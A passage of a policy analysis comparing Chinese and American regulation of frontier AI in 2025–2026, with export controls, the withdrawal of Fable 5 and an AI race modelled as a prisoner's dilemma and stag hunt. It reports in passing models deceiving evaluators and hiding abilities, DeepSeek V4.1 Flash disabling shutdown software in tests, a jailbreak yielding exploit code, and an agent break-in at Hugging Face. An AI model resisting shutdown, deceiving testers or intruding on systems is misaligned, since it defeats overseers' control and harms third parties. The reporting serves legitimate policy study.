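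Version 3.0 is more specific. It warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). It also discusses models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the access it needs, that a person approve risky actions, and that the operator cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it.

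The document also counts foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies. Chinese negotiators who raise American chip restrictions in a dialogue on AI safety would therefore be following their government's definition of the subject.

### Safety bodies and company promises

China has no equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI that routinely tests frontier models for the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association is meant to be their counterpart. But Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and did not appear to be set up to test models. The association is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one of them to lead.

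The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT expanded the benchmark in 2026 to include frontier risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part. The testing is therefore a voluntary service rather than an inspection.

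In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets warning levels and red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-copying and other dangers. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that the laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these thresholds.

CAICT also runs the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024, promising to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about their models. An update in July 2025 added promises to take part in international exchanges and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", without specifying which risks. Five more companies joined, including ZTE and Vivo. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was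 missing from this second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them.

| Measure | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Content, data and filings for public services |
| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | Binding but general | Support for AI, ethics and risk monitoring |
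| Standard GB/T 45654 (November 2025) | Recommended; supports filings | Tests of data and answers |
| Safety frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–2026) | Guidance | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| Company commitments (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing and transparency |

### New rules on agents, and testing before release

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour, and gives users the final say over decisions. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If they finish it, Chinese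 companies would for the first time have to meet a technical standard for how AI systems act rather than for the content they produce.

Until then, the binding rules of 2026 follow the older pattern. In April, the CAC and four other departments issued rules for AI companions and similar services, and these rules took effect on 15 July. They prohibit content that encourages self-harm or emotional dependency. An earlier draft called for a security assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026). A very capable model with few users would not meet either threshold.

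No published Chinese rule yet requires pre-release testing for dangerous abilities. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum published after Xi's July speech in Shanghai, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more such testing and stricter limits on what companies can release. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Beijing was taking safety more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier, but she described its existing demands on the underlying models as modest. A third, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, cautioned that when Chinese leaders speak of "control", they may mean political control or reliance on domestic technology.

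In early November an official at the economic planning agency said the agency was speeding up new safety standards and intended to build security measures into AI development. This could lead to the testing that Schaefer predicted, but the agency has not announced which abilities developers would test for or what result would block a release.

### Plans to restrict open-weight models

In his July speech, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, but around the same time the Commerce Ministry was meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* analysed a Reuters report on these meetings and noted that any limit on an open model would have to be imposed before its release.

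On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
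- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or a similar measure.

No Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test could cover many more models because the draft does not specify which rankings count.

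Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China's proposed export ban covers AI systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from closed test environments and copying themselves. This is the closest that Chinese regulation has come to the scientists' red lines on cyberattacks and self-copying. But because the ban would apply only to exports, a company could still build such a system and keep it in China, where it might escape or attack a foreign network over the internet.

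The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse by non-state actors and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk puts more weight on protecting intellectual property and points out that China has used the list in recent years to gain leverage from technologies it dominates. The draft supports both explanations. The ban on hacking tools makes sense as a safety measure, while the thresholds for size and ranking would cover valuable models whether or not they are dangerous.

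Open-weight releases will probably continue. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. Concordia AI's analysts concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight", according to a headline listed in the organisation's *AI Safety in China*. In early November, while the draft was open for comment, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the proposed size limit. How far the controls restrict releases will depend largely on whether officials ever refuse an "automatic" licence.

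The government expects to adopt the rules by the end of 2026, according to a source quoted in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. Companies must already register certain transfers of the listed technologies. Developers want to know whether they may still train or run their best models on foreign-owned servers abroad. Many need those servers for access to advanced chips.

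Some developers have become more cautious in the meantime. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft may not be the only reason. Z.ai had warned organisations about flaws in their software before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft. Alibaba had also withheld an earlier model's weights, apparently for business reasons.

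### How far Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It looked for a specific safety result for each named model, on topics from toxic language to dangerous abilities. Only 31 releases (3.6%) had one, and only nine had one by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

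The 3.6% figure measures what companies publish, and they may test more than that. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. Under this method, a company that tested its flagship and then released ten smaller versions would score badly. SemiAnalysis's study also has no comparable figure for American companies. The finding about frontier models is more worrying, because these dangers should appear first in the most capable models.

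The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. It gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business grades in the D range and found that none of them had a public safety framework. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that no company from any country scored above the C range. The institute's reviewers also praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

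Outside tests suggest that the missing results matter. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model was safer than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun used the same public interface as any customer. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

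## How the United States regulates frontier AI, and how the two systems differ

A Chinese company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch a chatbot, while no published American rule requires anything similar. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own models at the government's request. The largest American developers are now subject to state transparency laws and a federal testing framework that the White House keeps secret, and they face the threat of export controls.

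### From Biden's reporting rule to the AI Action Plan

President Biden issued the first federal rule aimed at frontier models in an executive order of October 2023. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests, but it did not have to pass a test or wait for approval.

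Regulators like compute thresholds because developers can measure compute and know before training whether they will exceed the limit. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that compute is a poor measure of danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and a little additional training can give a finished model new abilities. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about two-thirds of the threshold amount of compute, so Biden's rule might not have covered it.

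Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and released his AI Action Plan in July. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026), a blog post that praised parts of the 23-page plan, called the plan deregulatory. But the plan kept a role for government testing. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

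CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give government testers their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They have done so since 2024, and many other leading developers have joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI has no power to restrict a model, whatever it finds. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director.

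### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main binding American law on frontier AI. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold Biden's executive order used, and puts the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model it releases. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a public authority if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release.

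The law defines incidents narrowly, counting loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems and stopped some computers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it. Any report would go to California's state government, so the federal officials responsible for the incident channel with China would hear of the incident only if California or the company told them.

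New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows the California law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

Trump wants to replace state AI laws with a lighter federal standard. On 11 December 2025 he ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a law overriding them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so he needs Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations.

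OpenAI has suggested a compromise, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California and New York rules, along with Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Another proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put a civilian agency in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, doesn't want oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus".

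Congress was still deadlocked in late September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete because the technology had moved on. Courts may settle some questions sooner than Congress does. The plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face rely on California's computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

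If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American companies would lose their main legal duty to report frontier AI incidents, and the US government would have even less information about such incidents to share with the Chinese government.

### The June order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the administration's approach. On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It set up the following process:

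- Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether its model is covered.
- If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses early.

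The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer for it. The test covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protection against outside threats.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to take a model off the market.

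### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

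On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

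The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and an existing export regulation. Officials sent the demand as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

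Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in the company's tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. Kessler maintained that the government had made its own assessment. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

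If Anthropic was right, the order removed a well-guarded American model while a Chinese model with the same relevant ability stayed in use. American export controls can't withdraw a model that a Chinese company has already released, so this kind of protection would work better if the Chinese government acted too.

The shutdown lasted 19 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Atlantic Council reports that the company agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. At first, Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations.

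On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He had set out the reasoning in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but after what happened to Anthropic, other companies can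 hardly treat a government request as optional.

Kessler's testimony supports this. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies don't follow the route in the June order. Critics on the right have similar worries. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

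Just Security raised a legal objection to calling it a licensing system, arguing that the administration couldn't lawfully require licences without an existing statutory power or a new law, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls do have a statutory basis, however. Anthropic obeyed the letter and negotiated, and the episode ended without a ruling on whether the government may use export controls this way.

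Conner's description fits the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but not open-weight models. The framework that officials finished in August excludes open-weight models and states that it doesn't restrict them after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, officials must keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them.

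Only participating companies get details of the AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A developer outside the process therefore can't tell whether its next model will need a review. De Mooy also found no published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with early access. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico the approvals were "almost vibes-based".

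### The September accord

On 29 September, five days after Xi's visit to the White House, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
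2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is therefore broader than the June order, which concerns only hacking. The accord's outside auditors resemble those in the scientists' Venice plan, but no regulator backs them. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

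Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

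Bessent could draw on the accord if American and Chinese officials exchange best practices for testing, as he proposed in November. He couldn't offer the accord as a binding American commitment, because a company can abandon it without breaking any rule.

### One model in both systems

Suppose a large company in California and a company in Beijing own identical copies of a closed, general-purpose chatbot that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is very good at hacking. Each company wants to offer it to the public in its own country.

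The Californian company tests the model by its own methods. It doesn't have to notify the federal government, and no government official has to approve what the chatbot says about American history. A prudent company will still ask whether the NSA considers the model covered and let officials test the model's hacking ability. If officials dislike the results, they can ask for a delay, and what happened to Anthropic gives the company a reason to agree. At launch, the company publishes the report that California requires.

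In Beijing, the company screens its training data, tests the chatbot's answers and sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC. The model could pass this review even if no official has tested whether it can break into a computer network.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company must tell before launch | No federal agency, unless it volunteers | The provincial CAC, then the national CAC |
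| What the tests cover | Catastrophic risks, by the company's methods; hacking, in a classified federal test | 31 risks, mostly in what the chatbot says |
| Who can stop the release | Formally nobody; in practice the Commerce Department, through export controls | The CAC, by not accepting the filing |
| What the public learns | The company's safety framework and its report on the model, but not the federal results | That the CAC has accepted the service, but not its test results |
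| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation in California; heavier ones for defying export controls; none under the accord | A warning or suspension, unless the company has broken another law |

The Los Angeles Times wrote in September that China already had a process similar to the new American framework. The two are similar in that officials in both countries can now hold up a launch, but the governments look for different things, so each could approve a model that the other would stop.

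If the companies publish the model's weights, the American framework would no longer apply, though California's law still would. China's draft export rules would require a licence because the model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. If Beijing adopts the draft and applies it strictly, China could have a tighter check on open-weight releases than the United States.

### Do different goals rule out common standards?

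Chinese regulators designed their chatbot test largely to protect political order. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead and now treats access to their best models as a matter of national security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls this shift the "securitisation" of frontier AI. On one view, governments with such different aims can't agree on what a safe model is.

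Politics gives that view some support. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for the kind of political answers that Chinese officials require, so the same answer could help a model in Beijing and count against it in Washington. Many Americans also dislike requiring government approval. The James Madison Institute argues that any such requirement will eventually become a tool of political power. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and benefit Chinese rivals.

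The United States and China can use the same test for AI models' hacking ability even if they disagree about political speech. Both governments have shown that they fear this ability, the United States through the NSA's threshold and China through its draft export ban. California's law and the Chinese draft use the same compute figure, which would give officials a rough way to decide which models to discuss.

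The United States and China both check models before release, but they currently have little to compare, because China's required tests mostly measure content and the American hacking test is classified. This weakens the opposite view, that coordination is now easier because the two states could compare their tests. The most similar testing happens outside the formal approval systems, at CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both test models for dangerous abilities. Testers like these could compare methods well before regulators did.

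Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the difference in goals. Detailed test results show a rival what a model can do to a network, and the tasks in a classified test may reveal which attacks the NSA worries about. The administration blocked American laboratories from giving even UK AISI early access to their models until 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). It is unlikely to offer China what it was denying Britain, a close ally, in September.

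China's participation would also matter, but American rules can do little to secure it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House built its framework around voluntary cooperation with developers, not with laboratories in rival countries. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

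The two sides could start by sharing severity scores for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. These scores would be less sensitive than test results, and a government could send one through the incident channel without revealing the technique. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Both sides would still have to apply the scale in the same way, which is hard when companies and officials in one country couldn't agree on how serious the Amazon finding was.

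### What mutual recognition would require

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts the other country's test results instead of repeating the tests. The CAC, for example, would accept an American result on the imagined model's hacking ability, and American officials would accept a Chinese one.

Each country would first need a rule that the foreign test could satisfy, and neither has a published rule requiring a model to pass a government test for dangerous abilities before release. The two governments would then have to agree on the tasks, the budget, the pass mark and whether testers switch off the safeguards. They couldn't do this if the threshold were classified. De Mooy points out that American export rules long set public thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Governments could also publish thresholds for AI and keep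 their assessment methods secret.

Each side would also have to trust the other's testers. The two sides could build that trust by testing the same open-weight model separately and comparing results, since both can download an identical copy. British and American testers have already examined Kimi K3 together, and a Chinese laboratory could run the same tasks on the same weights. If the results differed, the testers could look for the cause without giving anyone access to a secret model.

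Closed models are harder to handle because a regulator would need evidence that the model on sale is the one the foreign laboratory tested, and the developer would have to resubmit it after any change that might add dangerous abilities.

Finally, each government would want to keep the power to stop a model in an emergency, even if the model had passed the test. A government that used this power would have to give the other side its reasons. If Washington withdrew a recognised model with a letter as short on detail as the one Anthropic received, Chinese regulators couldn't tell whether the test had missed a danger or the company was in a dispute with the White House.

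## Why each country fears slowing down first

Suppose the US and China had agreed on a common test and a new American model failed it. The US government would have to hold the model back without being sure that China would do the same if a Chinese model failed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else does, can show when a country in that position would want to race anyway, and when it would prefer to hold back but would be too afraid to.

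### A race between two countries

In a simple model, the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American one listed first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But whatever China does, the United States does one point better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

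Now suppose that if either country races, a catastrophe follows with probability *p* and leaves both with −10 instead of the payoffs above. A country racing alone then gets an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*. Mutual restraint gives it 3, so a country that is sure of the other's restraint does better by racing only if *p* is below 1/14, or about 7%.

A country that expects the other to race faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it races too. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the country gets 1 − 11*p* on average by racing and −10*p* by holding back, so racing is better at any *p* below 1. Even at a 90% chance of catastrophe, it would get −8.9 by racing and −9 by holding back.

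Above the threshold, then, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, but once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. The obstacle is a lack of trust rather than greed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

Under these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country if it believes the chance that the other will also hold back is at least (1 − *p*)/13*p*.

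| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 3 | 3.3 | 0.45 | −0.5 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 3 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −1 | 69% |
| 20% | 3 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −2 | 31% |

Two governments that both believed the risk was 20% could therefore cooperate even if they distrusted each other a good deal. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for how AI models behave in such games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. With the payoffs used here, however, the same race is a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% risk and a stag hunt at a 10% risk.

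The 7% threshold depends on the payoffs assumed in the example and is not a real-world estimate. If racing alone were worth 10 rather than 4, it would be attractive up to a 35% chance of catastrophe. If instead the catastrophe were worth −100, the threshold would fall to about 1%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns about the first case, in which a state risks catastrophic damage for a decisive advantage.

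*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone is always worse off. The model leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a future one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Which paper is right depends largely on how much weight leaders give to the risk of a future catastrophe.

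### What the game leaves out

The two countries may disagree about *p*. Suppose American leaders put it at 10% and Chinese leaders at 2%. China would race whatever the United States did. American leaders who knew this would race too, although they would have kept to a deal if Chinese leaders had also put *p* at 10%. For a deal to hold, both sides must be afraid, and each must know that the other is.

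The game also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. That assumption keeps the mutual race stable, but it may be wrong. If a lone racer caused a catastrophe 10% of the time and two racers 20%, a country facing a racing rival would get −1 by holding back and −1.2 by joining in. Holding back would then be the better choice even without trust. Two racers could be more dangerous than one if the danger comes mainly from rushing, since a leader with no close rival has time to be careful. This is less plausible if the danger comes from anyone reaching a certain level of AI capability.

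The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government that wanted to slow down would have to restrain firms competing for customers and investors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree.

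Real countries also start from unequal positions. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that America leads by six months to a year. He argues that a leading country has never signed away its overall advantage in a strategically critical technology, and that a trailing country has never accepted limits before deciding that it had lost. His example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to America's 846, after Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country couldn't afford the arms race. China still believes it can win, so McGuire thinks Washington must first convince it otherwise.

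Finally, the game has only one round, but the two countries will deal with each other repeatedly. Over many rounds, a country can respond to cheating by racing in the next one, which gives both a reason not to cheat. That deterrent is weaker if either side thinks the winner of a single round could become too powerful to punish.

### Why more rivals, and sometimes more information, add to the danger

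*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build AI first. Every team builds AI, and each chooses how careful to be. A team can improve its chances by skimping on safety, but a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Each team's skill is random. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, between 0 and 1. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* explains that a team gets 1 − *e* if another team wins. A rival's win is therefore worth as much to a team as its own when *e* is 0, and nothing when *e* is 1.

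The danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. When American and Chinese officials describe the other side's victory as intolerable, they are in effect describing high enmity. If they believe it, they have more reason to risk disaster to finish first.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, found that the effect depends on how close the rivals are. Rivals who learn they are close may cut corners to win, but those who learn they are far apart will compete less. The paper also found that races in which a small lead is worth a lot are generally at least as dangerous as other races, and often more so.

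American and Chinese models are months apart, so the more worrying of these results may apply. It suggests that the new dialogue would be safer if the two countries exchanged test methods and accounts of accidents rather than details of how strong their unreleased models are.

### What American leaders say

Trump has said little in public to suggest he thinks the danger is above any such threshold. On 13 September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he attributed the calls for a slowdown to a "SICK conspiracy" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). That week he also called AI dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed was a strong and smart president, the Los Angeles Times reported. Racing is attractive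 to a leader who believes the prize is large and the danger is small.

His administration has not always acted on those beliefs. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the Los Angeles Times found that frontier models had alarmed parts of the government, though officials disagreed over whether to negotiate with China. But the administration's measures have mostly been about hacking, and an official can want strict controls on a model that finds software flaws without believing that AI might escape human control.

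In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September for slowing down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

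He proposed three steps rather than a halt. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as it is possible and verifiable.

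According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because slowing further could let Chinese projects pull ahead. He believes those projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he expects a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

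This condition is hard to reconcile with his reason for wanting more time. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates put the American lead at well under a year, and the United States can use that lead only once. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead, which is one reason he supports chip controls, or from China also slowing down. He told CBS that a joint speed limit was a long-term goal and would probably be very difficult, according to Boston 25 News.

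In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic's self-interest makes Amodei's argument easier for Beijing to dismiss, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asked what a "lead" means, since one country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories. He also found a contradiction in the essay, since Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey China. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei presents loss of control and Chinese domination as alternatives, and either would be bad for the United States.

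Bauschard's other point also goes against McGuire's advice. He cites a warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Convincing China that it can't catch up might therefore lead to either a treaty or a war. The Soviet precedent is a limited guide, because Gorbachev did not think a machine might soon make the American advantage irreversible.

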